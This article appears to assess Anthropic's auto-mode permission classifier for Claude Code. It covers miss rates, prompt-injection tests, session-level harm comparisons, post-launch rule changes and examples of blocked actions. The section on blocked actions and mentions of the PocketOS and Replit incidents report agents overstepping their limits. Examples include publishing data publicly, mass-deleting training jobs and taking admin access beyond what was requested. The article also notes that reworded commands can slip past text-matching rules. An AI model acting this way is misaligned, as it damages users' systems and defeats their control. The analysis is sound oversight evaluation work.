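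How often auto mode misses an operator's dangerous actions depends on what the operator's users ask for. If a tenth of those actions resembled the ones in Ji and colleagues' test and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, auto mode would miss about 23% of them. If half did, it would miss about 49%. An operator whose users name the exact branch or job they mean can expect a rate nearer the lower end, though this is a guess from two small samples.

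A low rate of successful attacks can also be weak evidence that the gate works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves were resisting nearly every attack.

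### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used May and June 2026 sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data, and included only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored the actions from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for them. A severity of 0 meant a reversible change in the user's own workspace, 7 meant deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

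Because those scales were separate, Anthropic could count serious harm (severity of at least 7) that the user had not explicitly asked for. It appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often each mode's sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flagged all of those. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions overall, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode would look better only because its sessions raised more false alarms. If manual sessions raised more false alarms, manual mode would look better instead.

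Users also chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work that can cause severe harm, regardless of how well people review it. But Claude works about nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so an auto-mode session may contain more actions that could go wrong.

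A model graded the sessions, and Anthropic has not published the number of sessions or a check of the grades against human judgment. The comparison is still useful evidence that auto mode had not caused an obvious rise in serious harm. To measure the difference properly, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to each mode and examine a sample of all their sessions.

### Changes since launch

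After Apollo's first attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more context. It can now use information about whether a code repository is public before Claude uploads to it. Claude Code also checks for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. So the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, Apollo's attacks are artificial and more malicious than anything Claude would normally do.

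Other changes deal directly with consent. Anthropic's configuration guide now separates "soft" rules, which a user's explicit request can override, from "hard" rules, which nothing the user types can override. The rule against overwriting shared history is soft, while the built-in rule against leaking data is hard, so anyone who wants to send the data must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A mistaken judgment about consent should therefore no longer matter for the most serious leaks, as long as the classifier recognises the leak.

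For soft rules, an approval has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. To authorise overwriting a branch's history, for example, the user has to say so and specify the branch. "Clean up the repo" is not enough, and neither is general permission to overwrite history. Each approval normally covers one action, which addresses the earlier mistake of treating one approval as permission for the next action. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions, so it is unclear how well the classifier follows these rules.

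Some newer rules don't depend on predicting an action's effects. The classifier now blocks the deletion of a database or similar resource unless Claude created it during the session or the user named it. A rule like this would have covered the deletion of PocketOS's storage volume, whatever the agent guessed about its effects, because the conversation alone can show who created the volume and whether anyone asked to delete it.

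The classifier also treats a limit the user states in conversation as a reason to block, even for actions it would normally allow. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit would count. But the classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation at each check, and Claude Code summarises long conversations to shorten them, which can remove the message that stated the limit. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen, because Claude Code applies fixed rules before consulting the classifier.

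Other rules have become looser. At launch, the classifier blocked direct uploads to a project's main branch, but now it generally allows them if the contents pass its other checks. Edits inside the project still skip the classifier, except for edits to a list of protected files, so much of the gap that Ji and colleagues found remains.

### What people still review

Anthropic uses auto mode by default for its own work and describes three actions that the classifier blocked:

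- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors.
- When someone asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

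In the billing case, the classifier could compare the request with the role because both were in text it could read. That is easier than working out which branches a user considers old. The company chose these examples, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does.

A count of blocked actions is also hard to interpret. Gusto found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions, as it did in Anthropic's launch test, about 10% of sessions with just 26 actions would contain a false block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know whether blocking them prevented any harm.

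Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The person in charge of a production system can decide whether to permit an action, while the classifier can only infer permission from what that person has typed. But the poor record of Anthropic's testers on dangerous commands is a reason to doubt that just any approval prompt will do. The prompt has to make clear what would change. Otherwise, approval is no better evidence of consent than a request to "clean up old branches".

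Users can require such a prompt for chosen commands while leaving auto mode on for everything else. These rules match the text of a command, so an equivalent command written differently can bypass the prompt. For a stricter check, Anthropic suggests a small program that inspects the full text of each command.

Some customers have also added reviews for messages. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they are sent. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the manager of platform engineering has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he does not want Claude to act for him when he communicates with another person.
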